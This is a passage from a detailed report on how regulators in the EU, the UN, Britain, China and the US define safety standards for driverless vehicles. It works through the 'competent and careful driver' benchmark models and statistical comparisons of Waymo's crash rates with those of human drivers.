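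The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) contains the EU's rules for approving fully automated vehicles. As adopted, it gives an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, based on European crash data for cars, buses and trucks. Manufacturers may use another measure if they show that the system creates no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport.

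At an average speed of 30 mph, one death per 10 million hours means one per 300 million miles, about a third of the overall American rate. At 15 mph it means one per 150 million miles, so a limit set per hour allows slower vehicles more deaths per mile.

A fleet would need to drive about 30 million hours without a death to show with 95% confidence that it met the limit. The EU has allowed driverless vehicles since 2022 under a scheme that limits each type to 1,500 registrations a year, according to Europalov (2026), a Norwegian guide to EU law. If 1,500 vehicles each drove 12 hours a day, they would take more than four years to reach that total. A company therefore has to use simulation and other evidence to argue before launch that it will meet the limit.

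### The United Nations rules

*UN Regulation No. 157*, published by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive on highways but can ask the person at the wheel to take over. It requires these systems to be free of "unreasonable risk", defined as a higher overall level of risk than that of a "competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". The benchmark is therefore the overall risk of careful drivers, not average ones.

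The regulation also requires that, in individual situations its detailed rules don't settle, a system limit the risk of a collision at least as well as a competent and careful driver could. The original text, which the legal research site Lexploria reproduces, listed conditions for cut-ins, where another car moves into the lane just ahead. One was that the other car's sideways movement had been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

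In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted much broader rules, which also cover cars with no driver. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) dates the adoption to June 24. The rules come in two versions because countries belong to different treaties. One is Regulation 185, for countries that approve vehicles before sale (UNECE 2026). The other is a global technical regulation under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States.

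UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules were expected to take effect in about a month, while the British government expected early 2027. The later date fits Regulation 185 better, because its treaty gives countries six months to object.

The central principle is that a system must perform at least as well as a competent and careful driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The rules set no crash rate. The law firm Sidley explains in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that they rely instead on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. Manufacturers must also have audited safety procedures and report on how their cars perform after launch. In UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems*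 (2026), Japan's representative notes that the new rules give these requirements more weight than strict pass-or-fail tests.

A draft amendment to UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would leave much of the definition of a careful driver to the manufacturer. It describes the competent and careful driver as a "general concept" and would have manufacturers explain how they apply it. They could compare the car with a model of a human driver, assess its behavior, or combine methods, and no method would be presumed better than the others. Two companies could therefore define the careful driver differently and both comply. UNECE (2026) expected a vote on the amendment in March 2027.

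### Great Britain

British law already holds human drivers to the standard of a careful driver, as the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* notes. A driver who falls below that standard commits careless driving, and one who falls far below it commits dangerous driving.

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* extends the standard to automated vehicles. Section 2, which is not yet in force, requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and Britain's roads safer with the vehicles than without them. The government can't authorize any vehicle under the Act until Parliament has approved the principles.

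The UK government consulted on draft safety principles for automated vehicles from June 17 to September 9, 2026. The draft has ten principles, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026) expects the final version to reach Parliament in 2027.

The Act allows a higher standard, but the government proposes only that automated cars match careful and competent drivers. In *Automated vehicles*, it argues that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard. It also expects that going beyond the UN rules would delay the cars and their benefits.

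The government expects the second aim to follow from the first. It reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful driver, the whole fleet will be as safe as careful drivers and the roads will become safer. That is likely if the cars mostly replace average drivers. It might not happen if the cars add a lot of traffic, or if they do well in tests but badly in situations the tests missed. As a check, the Act requires the government to assess the fleet's performance every year.

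The draft principles describe behavior: controlling the vehicle, anticipating and reacting to hazards, obeying traffic rules, dealing with other road users and adapting to conditions. Two British agencies have already adapted the driving examiners' framework to assess automated vehicles.

The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more demanding version of the careful driver standard for lane keeping systems. It defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter the national training program for driving examiners. This resembles a high rank among drivers, but the rank is based on examiners' judgment of skill, and nobody has shown what crash rate it corresponds to.

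### China and the United States

China published its first mandatory standard for automated driving systems on July 30, 2026, according to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* (2026). The standard replaces a voluntary one from 2024 and takes effect on July 1, 2027. It covers passenger and goods vehicles, including those that need a person ready to take over, but not automated parking. Manufacturers must test their systems in simulation, on test grounds and on roads, according to Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026).

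*自动驾驶技术的安全性如何？* (车市新探, 2026), a car column on the Chinese site Sina, describes the safety level required in China as that of a "qualified and attentive human driver". The system must also pose no unreasonable risk to its users or others. Inspectors will check the manufacturer's safety procedures and its safety case, then run tests to confirm them. The wording is close to the UN's, and China's representative told the UN working group that the national rules build on the UN draft with more detailed provisions.

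American federal law has no comparable standard of driving. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, which cover things like brakes and airbags. They don't need approval before selling the vehicles. NHTSA can order a recall if a vehicle has a defect that creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, injury or death. The law doesn't define that risk by comparison with an average or careful human driver.

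A good crash record does not protect a company from a recall. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had passed stopped school buses, although the company knew of no injuries. The recall addressed how the cars behaved in one situation, regardless of their overall crash rate. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, Waymo uses similar language for its own decisions, committing to approve a new service only if that creates no "unreasonable risks to safety".

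The new UN rules may change the American approach, but they don't require it to change. Countries in the 1998 agreement are expected to start the process of adopting such rules, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), and a country that decides it can't adopt them must explain why. A 2026 House bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, proposed that companies prepare a safety case.

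### Two careful drivers made of equations

Regulation 157 turns the legal phrase "competent and careful driver" into a test. Its guidance covers three emergencies on a highway: another car cuts in, the car ahead changes lanes and reveals a slower or stopped one, or the car ahead brakes suddenly. Engineers simulate each emergency many times with different speeds and distances. If a model of a competent and careful driver avoids the crash, the crash counts as preventable and the automated car must avoid it too. If the model crashes, the automated car may crash as well, although under the regulation it should still avoid some of these crashes.

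The guidance offers two models, and both can only brake, not steer. The regulation calls them performance models 1 and 2, but the names "fixed-delay model" and "fuzzy model" are easier to tell apart.

**The fixed-delay model.** In a cut-in, this driver goes through the same steps every time:

1. It ignores the other car until that car's center is more than 0.375 m from the center of its own lane, since cars normally wander that much.
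2. It takes 0.4 seconds to recognize the risk.
3. It takes another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
4. It brakes only if the cars would collide within 2 seconds at their current speeds.
5. Its braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s², which is close to an emergency stop.

With these values, the driver reacts quickly but does not anticipate danger. It never eases off the accelerator when a situation looks like it could become dangerous.

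The fuzzy model comes from *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022), by Mattas and colleagues. It was meant to correct earlier models, which they argued ignored people's ability to drive defensively. It is called "fuzzy" because it rates danger on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of treating each situation as safe or unsafe.

It starts by checking whether the other car is moving sideways fast enough to get in the way:

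sideways gap / sideways speed < (gap ahead + length of both cars) / difference in speed + 0.1

The left side is the time until the other car enters the automated car's path. The right side is roughly the time the automated car needs to pass it completely. If the other car would get there first, the model calculates two distances, using u for the automated car's speed and w for the other car's, in meters per second:

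safe distance = 0.75u + u²/(2 × 4) − w²/(2 × 7) + 2

unsafe distance = 0.75u + u²/(2 × 6) − w²/(2 × 7)

Here 0.75 is the reaction time in seconds, 4 m/s² is comfortable braking, 6 m/s² is the hardest the model will brake, and 7 m/s² is the hardest the other car might brake. The model subtracts 2 m from the real gap and compares the result with the safe and unsafe distances. It does nothing above the safe distance, brakes at 4 m/s² below the unsafe distance, and brakes more gently in between. A separate calculation, based on the difference in speed, raises the braking toward 6 m/s² when a collision is imminent.

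### A worked cut-in

Suppose an automated car is traveling at 60 km/h (37 mph) and a car in the next lane is 11 m ahead, traveling at 40 km/h (25 mph). Each car is 4.5 m long, and they are 1.6 m apart sideways. The slower car starts to move into the automated car's lane at 1 m/s, so their paths will overlap after 1.6 seconds. Meanwhile, the gap ahead shrinks by 5.6 m every second.

| Seconds after the other car starts to move | Gap ahead | Fixed-delay model | Fuzzy model |
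|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.0 m | Sees no risk yet | Identifies the risk |
| 0.38 | 8.9 m | Starts to assess the risk | Still reacting |
| 0.75 | 6.8 m | Still assessing the risk | Starts braking |
| 1.53 | 2.5 m without braking | Starts braking | Already slowing |
| Result | – | Hits the other car about 14 km/h (9 mph) faster than it is going | Avoids it with at least 2 m to spare |

The fuzzy model avoids the crash even if it never brakes harder than 4 m/s², about half the fixed-delay model's deceleration. It succeeds because it starts braking more than three quarters of a second earlier.

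This crash is unpreventable under the fixed-delay model, so an automated car may have it, but it is preventable under the fuzzy model, so the car must avoid it. At these speeds and with this sideways movement, avoiding a crash takes a starting gap of about 12 m under the fixed-delay model and at most 9 m under the fuzzy model. The regulation allows guidance from either model and does not state which one applies when their results differ.

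The equations also suggest that the fixed-delay model could brake too late and the fuzzy model could brake unnecessarily. If the other car moved over at 2 m/s, it would be in the automated car's path after 0.8 seconds, but the fixed-delay model would not start braking until 1.34 seconds. If the other car were 30 m ahead and drifted sideways at only 0.23 m/s, the fuzzy model would brake at 3.7 m/s² as long as the drift continued, even if that car never left its lane.

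### Tests against real near-crashes

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both models on 38 near-crashes from the SHRP 2 recordings, all cut-ins in which the driver had braked and avoided a collision. They reconstructed each event from video and radar, removed the driver's braking so that the car kept a constant speed, and then let each model control the brakes.

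| | Human drivers | Fixed-delay model | Fuzzy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Typical start of braking, compared with the human | – | 0.5 seconds later | 0.7 seconds earlier |
| Braked while the other car was still in its own lane | 63% | 35% | 71% |

The fixed-delay model did not brake in four of the events, none of which ended in a crash. Its timing figures cover the other 34 events, and it braked later than the human in 27 of them.

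The fixed-delay model crashed in 3 of the 24 events where the driver's response mattered, or 13%. With so few events, the true share for similar cut-ins could be anywhere from about 3% to 32%. In the other 14 events, the cars would not have touched even if the driver had done nothing, so counting all 38 understates the problem.

In all three crashes, the other car moved sideways quickly. People seem to respond sooner when a situation is more urgent, but the fixed-delay model always responds 1.15 seconds after the same threshold is reached. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the model can't represent a competent and careful driver in near-crashes.

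The fuzzy model braked more than 2 seconds before the human in five events. In one of them, it braked for a car still two lanes away. A careful driver might respond earlier than these people did, but probably not to every small movement in another lane. A benchmark this cautious could classify a crash as preventable when no real driver would have prevented it, which would make the legal standard stricter than its wording.

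The comparison favors the human drivers in one way, because the researchers used only events that ended without a crash. This probably matters little, since only 3 of the 685 cut-ins they started with were crashes. They also left out events in which distraction contributed or the driver steered away.

Other features of the sample suggest its drivers were not especially careful. Two thirds were under 35. SHRP 2 also found most near-crashes by searching for hard braking or swerving, so a driver who noticed the other car early and slowed gently would usually not appear in the data. If a careful driver would have braked before these drivers did, the fixed-delay model is even further from the legal standard than the results suggest.

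The study covers only one of the three emergencies, and the fixed-delay model may do better in the other two. According to the regulation's simulations, the model can avoid hitting a car ahead that brakes at up to 1 g if it starts with a two-second gap.

### Waymo's attentive driver

Olleja and colleagues suggest that future benchmarks should consider Waymo's NIEON model, which represents a non-impaired driver with eyes always on the conflict. The modeled driver has no fixed reaction time. This driver expects others to keep behaving normally and responds on seeing evidence that this expectation is wrong. Evidence builds up faster when a car swerves than when it drifts, so the driver responds sooner to a swerve. Waymo's researchers fitted the response times to recorded human reactions.

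NIEON is stricter than the legal standard in one respect, because it assumes a driver who watches every conflict from the start. No careful person does this, since even good drivers check their mirrors and sometimes look the wrong way. But NIEON's reactions are those of a typical attentive person, so it does not model an exceptionally skilled driver.

In 2022 Waymo researchers compared NIEON with the company's own system in simulations of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. They put each in the place of a driver responding to someone else's mistake. NIEON prevented 62.5% of the crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. Waymo's system prevented 75% and reduced the risk by 93%.

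The results suggest that attention alone would prevent many deaths. But the researchers started with crashes that a person had already failed to avoid, and almost any other driver would do better on that sample. The results therefore don't show that an attentive driver has 62.5% fewer fatal crashes than the average driver, and the figure can't be compared with the 33% advantage that Goodall estimated for model driving. The difference between Waymo's system and NIEON is also based on a small number of crashes, which Waymo simulated itself.

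### The child in Santa Monica

This kind of model became part of the public dispute over the Waymo car that struck a child near a Santa Monica school. Waymo reported that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact. It said that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Waymo did not publish the detailed analysis.

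A small difference in reaction time could produce this large difference in impact speed. If both the car and the simulated driver started at 17 mph and braked at 0.774 g, the car needed to begin braking only about 0.3 seconds earlier than the driver, which is a plausible advantage for a machine. Braking earlier could also have mattered a great deal to the child, because impact energy rises with the square of the speed, so an impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph.

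The more important assumption is that the human driver was also traveling at 17 mph. Suppose a driver with the same reaction time had slowed to 12 mph because of the double-parked cars and the children nearby, and the child had run out when the car was at the same point. If that reaction time was longer than about 0.3 seconds, the driver would have stopped before reaching the child, so slowing by 5 mph would have helped more than Waymo's faster reaction did.

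This calculation shows that Waymo's comparison leaves out Koopman's question of whether the car should already have slowed down. It doesn't prove that a careful person would have been driving at 12 mph. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car was cautious enough, given the nearby school and the time of day. By the legal standard of a careful driver, that question matters at least as much as how quickly the car braked.

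### What the models leave out

The number of crashes a driver has depends on how often the driver gets into conflicts as well as on how well they respond:

crashes per mile = conflicts per mile × crashes per conflict

The models in Regulation 157 and NIEON are mainly benchmarks for how well a car avoids crashing once a conflict has begun. The SHRP 2 drivers had about 269 conflicts per million miles, of which 58 were crashes and the rest near-crashes. An automated car that was half as likely to crash in each conflict but got into three times as many would respond better than those drivers and still have 87 crashes per million miles, 50% more than they had.

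Good drivers avoid many conflicts by leaving a larger gap, slowing near parked cars or staying out of another driver's blind spot. Mattas and colleagues found that even the limited anticipation in the fuzzy model greatly reduced the number of unpreventable cases. But that model predicts only a few seconds ahead and takes the car's speed and position at the start of the conflict as given, so it cannot represent a driver who slows down because a school is nearby.

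The models also leave out the mistakes that start a conflict. No test of how a system responds to a cut-in would reveal that it runs red lights or fails to recognize pedestrians. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*. They tested Autoware, an open-source driving system used mainly in research, on 14 driving skills in simulation. In the cut-in test, the hardest cases required harder braking than people had used in 99% of recorded cut-ins. Autoware avoided a collision in all 36 cases, though it overreacted in about four fifths of them.

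The system failed 8 of the other 13 skills and collided in 79% of cases where someone crossed the road away from a crosswalk. In simulated city traffic, its estimated crash rate was about 3,000 per million miles, a thousand times the human rate. Commercial systems are much better, but the result shows that performance in one type of emergency is weak evidence of a system's overall risk. The 99% figure is also a rank among events, not drivers, so passing the hardest cases does not put a system among the safest 1% of people.

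Britain and the Netherlands plan to assess behavior, which can cover more of what the models miss. An examiner can fail a car for passing a school too fast even if no child runs out, and anticipating hazards is one of the British draft's main themes. But examiners have to judge what counts as too fast, and they see only a small sample of a car's driving, which can be enough to identify a careless habit but not to measure a failure that happens once in a million miles.

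## How automated cars now on the road compare with people

Waymo is the only American company that regularly publishes how far its cars drive without a person at the wheel, so most of the evidence on automated cars' crash rates comes from its fleet. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company's figures imply that about 183 of their crashes injured somebody. Human drivers would have had about 1,024 such crashes over the same distance.

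| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

These figures include every crash of each type, whoever was at fault. The reduction in injury crashes ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. The overall reduction has changed little since the first 56.7 million miles, when it was 79%, according to Claims Journal (2026).

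### How Waymo builds its benchmark

Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where the cars operate. They keep only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. Then they make two adjustments.

The first correction is for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that police are not told about 32% of injury crashes, so the researchers divide the reported injury rate by 0.68. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 instead of 3.77, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The 32% is a national estimate, and reporting may differ between cities. Waymo doesn't make this correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes, so its advantage in those is probably larger than it looks.

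The second adjustment is for location. Dense parts of a city have more crashes per mile, so the researchers weight each area by how much the fleet drives there. This is fairer than using a citywide average, but it matches only areas, not individual streets. It also doesn't account for the time of day. Crash rates are higher late at night, so a fleet that drives more at night than other drivers do would look worse than it is.

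The units have to match too, because a collision between two cars can count as one crash or as two crashed vehicles. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A fleet's rate counts each of its own cars that crashes, so it should be compared with 3.3. Comparing it with 1.9 would make a fleet that crashes as often as human drivers look about three quarters worse.

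Some of the reduction in injuries comes from robotaxis driving between rides with nobody inside to hurt. This can't explain most of it, since airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board and the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large. Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records don't count untouched vehicles either. If one of its cars stopped abruptly and two cars behind it hit each other, that crash would not appear in the comparison.

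### The IIHS study

Waymo chose the methods behind its own figures, so an outside check is valuable. In July 2026 Teoh and colleagues at IIHS published one, using federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars drove 50 million driverless miles in that period, a figure the researchers still had to take from the company.

The main difficulty for Teoh and colleagues was the mismatch in crash reporting mentioned earlier. Until a rule change in 2025, companies had to report even trivial contacts, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. Human drivers leave around half of all crashes unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Waymo adds an estimate of those unreported crashes to the human count, while Teoh and colleagues removed the trivial crashes from the automated count.

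The researchers began with 1,692 federal records and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that were not really crashes, happened off public roads, occurred while a person was driving, or had no usable description, leaving 736. Three researchers read the written account of each one and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or famous name. They always counted an airbag deployment, but generally not a case where someone complained of pain and then left the scene. Two of the three had to agree on the final coding, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion.

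Of the 736 crashes, 159 were judged police-reportable or possibly so, and 64 of these involved driverless Waymo cars. Waymo's rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways. This is 68% lower (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%).

The comparison depends heavily on how the researchers classified incidents. Driverless Waymo cars had 372 of the 736 incidents. Counting them all would give 7.4 per million miles, 83% above the human rate, while counting only the 25 that the researchers considered clearly reportable would give 0.5, or 88% below it. The researchers cautiously included the doubtful cases as well. Waymo's rate would equal the human rate if they had wrongly excluded 139 of the 308 incidents they ruled out.

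| City | Waymo's driverless miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | All police-reportable crashes | Injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower | 82% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower | 78% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher | No injury crashes |

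The Austin result rests on too few crashes to show whether Waymo is safer than human drivers. Waymo had two crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 1.9, so its true rate could be anywhere from about one-eighth to nearly four times the human rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark.

The reduction in crashes is much smaller in San Francisco than in Phoenix, but the reductions in injury crashes are nearly the same. This is likely because human crashes without injuries are undercounted in San Francisco. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, note that California doesn't require these crashes to be entered in its state database, even when police have reported them. In the IIHS data, 53% of human crashes in San Francisco involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix.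 The human rate of 2.40 in San Francisco is therefore probably too low, and the 35% reduction too small. The injury figures are limited too, because they are based on only 14 Waymo crashes in all four cities.

The two studies also differ on the injury crash rate of human drivers in San Francisco. IIHS found 1.28 crashes per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. Correcting the IIHS figure for unreported crashes raises it only to about 1.9. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from location, because IIHS covered the whole urban region, including Oakland and the suburbs, while Waymo's benchmark gives more weight to the dense areas where its cars drive most. Waymo's current injury crash rate in San Francisco is 64% below the corrected IIHS rate, compared with 90% below Waymo's benchmark.

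Matching the location is better in principle, but this comparison shows that the choice of benchmark can affect the result more than chance does. Across all cities the two methods agree closely, with 81% fewer injury crashes in the IIHS study and 82% fewer in Waymo's, even though Waymo counts many minor injuries that IIHS excluded.

Neither study fully matches the kinds of road that Waymo's cars and human drivers used. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS data happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo's cars did more of their driving on slow streets than people did, their crashes would tend to be less severe for that reason alone.

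### The crashes that remain

Rear-end collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of those in its human benchmark. In most of them, another driver probably hit the Waymo car. Among the two-vehicle rear-end crashes in the IIHS study, driverless Waymo cars were hit 13 times and hit another vehicle twice. Per mile, they rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did and were rear-ended 40% less often, although the second difference could be due to chance.

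Waymo's largest improvement is at intersections, where it had 15 injury crashes and human drivers would have had 404. Without rear-end crashes, its injury crashes would be about 89% below the human benchmark. A car can contribute to being hit from behind by braking unexpectedly, so other drivers aren't to blame for all rear-end crashes. But while people drive most other vehicles, these crashes limit how far an automated car can reduce its total by driving better.

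Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's cars were, or may have been, the main cause of 10 of the 64 police-reportable crashes, or 0.2 per million miles. They had no equivalent figure for people. If human drivers are the main cause of about half the crashes they are in, their rate would be about 2.0 per million miles, ten times Waymo's. This estimate is rough, and the judgments about fault are based on the companies' own accounts.

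### Newer cars and professional drivers

The average driver is a fairly easy standard to meet, partly because many people drive old cars. A study led by the insurer Swiss Re, with Waymo, compared Waymo's cars with people driving newer cars. It covered about 25 million driverless miles and used liability claims, in which someone seeks payment from the other party's insurer. These claims reflect responsibility better than crash counts do.

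Waymo reports that its cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall, and 86% and 90% fewer than people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021. This implies that people in the newer cars had about 14% fewer property-damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than drivers overall. The newer-car group is therefore only a slightly higher standard, and modern safety equipment explains little of Waymo's advantage.

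The insurance claims for human drivers cover all roads, including freeways, which have fewer crashes per mile. That probably makes the comparison harder for Waymo. But Swiss Re grouped drivers by where they live, which may differ from where they drive.

A passenger's alternative to an automated car is often a ride-hail driver. Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* covers 5.6 million miles driven by ride-hail drivers in San Francisco between 2016 and 2018, excluding some high-speed roads. Cruise, a driverless-car company owned by General Motors, did the research with the University of Michigan and Virginia Tech. The drivers had 64.9 crashes of any size per million miles and 11.8 with a meaningful risk of injury.

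The second figure is several times Waymo's police-reportable rate in San Francisco, but the two figures count different kinds of crashes. Cruise defined risk mainly by the change in speed during the impact, and the crashes it counted may injure nobody and never reach the police. Scanlon and colleagues conclude that the study has too little information about damage and injuries for a fair comparison with automated cars. The study also doesn't show that ride-hail drivers are safer than other drivers, so they can't yet serve as a stricter standard.

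No study has compared Waymo's crash rate directly with that of sober, attentive drivers. Waymo's NIEON model of such a driver covers only individual conflicts, and nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. The best substitute is Goodall's estimate that a model driver has 33% fewer crashes than average, though the upper limit from the same data is 74%.

### Other operators

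American companies must report crashes but not mileage. The IIHS researchers found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles, 10 involving vehicles from Zoox, another robotaxi company, and 10 involving other companies' vehicles. Without mileage data, they could not calculate crash rates for these companies or for Waymo vehicles with a person supervising, which had 25 crashes.

Cruise's cars had 41 police-reportable crashes in driverless operation, nearly all of them in 2023. Human drivers would have that many in about 10 million miles, but Cruise didn't publish the matching mileage needed to tell whether its cars did better or worse. It stopped driverless operation in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

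Tesla's driverless cars had covered only about 380,000 miles by late July 2026, according to 凤凰网's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026). At the human rate in the IIHS study, people would average about 1.5 police-reported crashes over that distance, with about a one-in-five chance of having none. Even a record with no crashes would therefore not have shown that Tesla's cars were safer than the average driver. Waymo's results can't show this either, because they depend on Waymo's sensors, software and choice of roads.

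### How many miles prove that a car meets a bar

Suppose a car has a true rate of r crashes per mile. If its crashes follow a Poisson distribution, the chance of none in M miles is

P(no crashes) = e^(−rM)

To show with 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as a bar, a fleet has to drive so far without a crash that a car exactly at the bar would have had only a 5% chance of doing the same:

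e^(−rM) = 0.05, so M = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r

Here r is the rate the bar requires. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND applied this reasoning to deaths on American roads, where a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gives the 275 million miles mentioned earlier.

A stricter bar has a lower r, so it takes more miles. The table uses Waymo's benchmarks for the two kinds of injury crash and the American average for deaths. For each kind of crash, the last two rows use 0.18 and 0.032 times the average, which are the gamma model's earlier results with k at 1.40.

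| Bar | Miles without an injury crash | Miles without a serious-injury crash | Miles without a death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average driver | 0.8 million | 14 million | 275 million |
| Half the average | 1.6 million | 28 million | 550 million |
| Edge of the safest tenth | 4.4 million | 78 million | 1.5 billion |
| Edge of the safest hundredth | 25 million | 440 million | 8.7 billion |

A fleet driving 5 million miles a week would need about six years to reach 1.5 billion miles and 33 years to reach 8.7 billion, and its software would have changed many times by then.

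A fleet four times as safe as the average driver would still have about a 53% chance of at least one death in 275 million miles. A death would not prove that the cars were unsafe, but the fleet would have to drive further to show that they were safe enough. The 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 after one death, 6.3 after two and 7.8 after three, so one death raises the distance needed to show that the cars are safer than the average driver from 275 million to about 435 million miles.

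Scanlon and colleagues calculated how far a fleet would need to drive to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference from human drivers. On freeways, a system with 75% fewer fatal crashes would need 0.7 to 1.9 billion miles, depending on the city. A smaller improvement of 25% would take 8.4 to 21.4 billion miles to detect.

A city fleet may need fewer than 275 million miles. That figure is based on deaths per mile for the whole country, including freeways, and doesn't account for fatal crashes that involve more than one vehicle. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles on city roads other than freeways. At that rate, about 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough to meet the average bar.

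Driverless Waymo cars had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles that IIHS studied, but human drivers would have had only about one, so this record could easily be luck. Over the full 271 million miles, human drivers would have had about six. Waymo's published count of serious-injury crashes is small and includes fatal ones, so it limits how many fatal crashes there could have been, but it doesn't show whether Waymo's death rate is below the human average.

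### A confidence interval for serious injuries

Waymo reports 55 fewer serious-injury crashes than its benchmark for human drivers, a reduction of 94.8%. This implies about 58 crashes for human drivers (55 / 0.948) and 3 for Waymo. With so few Waymo crashes, chance could have made the fleet look considerably safer or less safe than it is.

The 95% confidence interval comes from asking which long-run averages could plausibly produce a count of three. The upper limit is the average, μ, at which three or fewer crashes would happen only 2.5% of the time:

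e^(−μ) × (1 + μ + μ²/2 + μ³/6) = 0.025

This gives μ = 8.77. The lower limit is the average at which three or more crashes would happen only 2.5% of the time:

1 − e^(−μ) × (1 + μ + μ²/2) = 0.025

This gives μ = 0.62. Dividing both limits by 58 gives 1% to 15% of the human rate, so Waymo's cars had 85% to 99% fewer serious-injury crashes than the benchmark, with a central estimate of 95%.

If all three of these crashes had been fatal, the same limits of 0.62 and 8.77 would apply to fatal crashes. The six fatal crashes expected from human drivers fall within those limits, so the published count alone isn't enough to show that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes than people are.

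The calculation accounts only for chance variation in Waymo's count. It treats the benchmark of 58 as exact and the count of three as complete. Waymo uses police reports to decide whether an injury was serious, and it marks a crash as unknown if it can't get the report in time. Two more serious crashes would lower the central estimate of the reduction to 91% and widen the range to 80% to 97%. If the true benchmark were half as high, three crashes would mean a reduction of 90%, with a range of 70% to 98%. Waymo would still be clearly safer than average in both cases.

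### Waymo against the four bars

The table compares each result with the average driver, the model driver, the cutoff for the safest tenth of drivers (82% fewer crashes than average), and a fixed multiple of average safety, here four times (75% fewer crashes).

| Result | Reduction, with 95% interval | Average driver | Model driver | Safest tenth | Four times safer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS, police-reportable crashes | 68% (60–75%) | Meets | Probably meets | Falls short | Probably falls short |
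| Waymo, injury crashes | 82% (79–85%) | Meets | Probably meets | Too close to call | Meets |
| Waymo, serious-injury crashes | 95% (85–99%) | Meets | Probably meets | Probably meets | Meets |
| Swiss Re, injury claims | 92% | Meets | Probably meets | Probably meets | Probably meets |

In all four results, Waymo's cars were much safer than the average driver on the city streets where they operate. Robotaxis add to traffic by driving empty between rides, which could cancel out some of that advantage. But with 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, the fleet would have to drive more than 5.6 miles for every human-driven mile it replaced before it had more injury crashes than it prevented.

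The evidence on the model driver is less direct. Goodall's figures come mostly from minor crashes across the country, and nobody has measured the same figures for Waymo's cities. But Waymo's reduction in injury crashes exceeds 74%, the top of the model driver's range, so its cars probably have fewer of these crashes than a sober, attentive person would.

Whether the cars match the safest tenth of drivers depends on the kind of crash. The IIHS figure falls short, but it includes many minor crashes that other drivers cause. For serious injuries, Waymo's rate is 15% of the human average even at the pessimistic end of its interval, just below the 18% needed to match the safest tenth. If k is 1.1 instead of 1.40, however, that threshold falls to 12%, and the pessimistic estimate no longer meets it. The threshold could be lower still if dangerous drivers account for a larger share of serious crashes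 than of minor ones.

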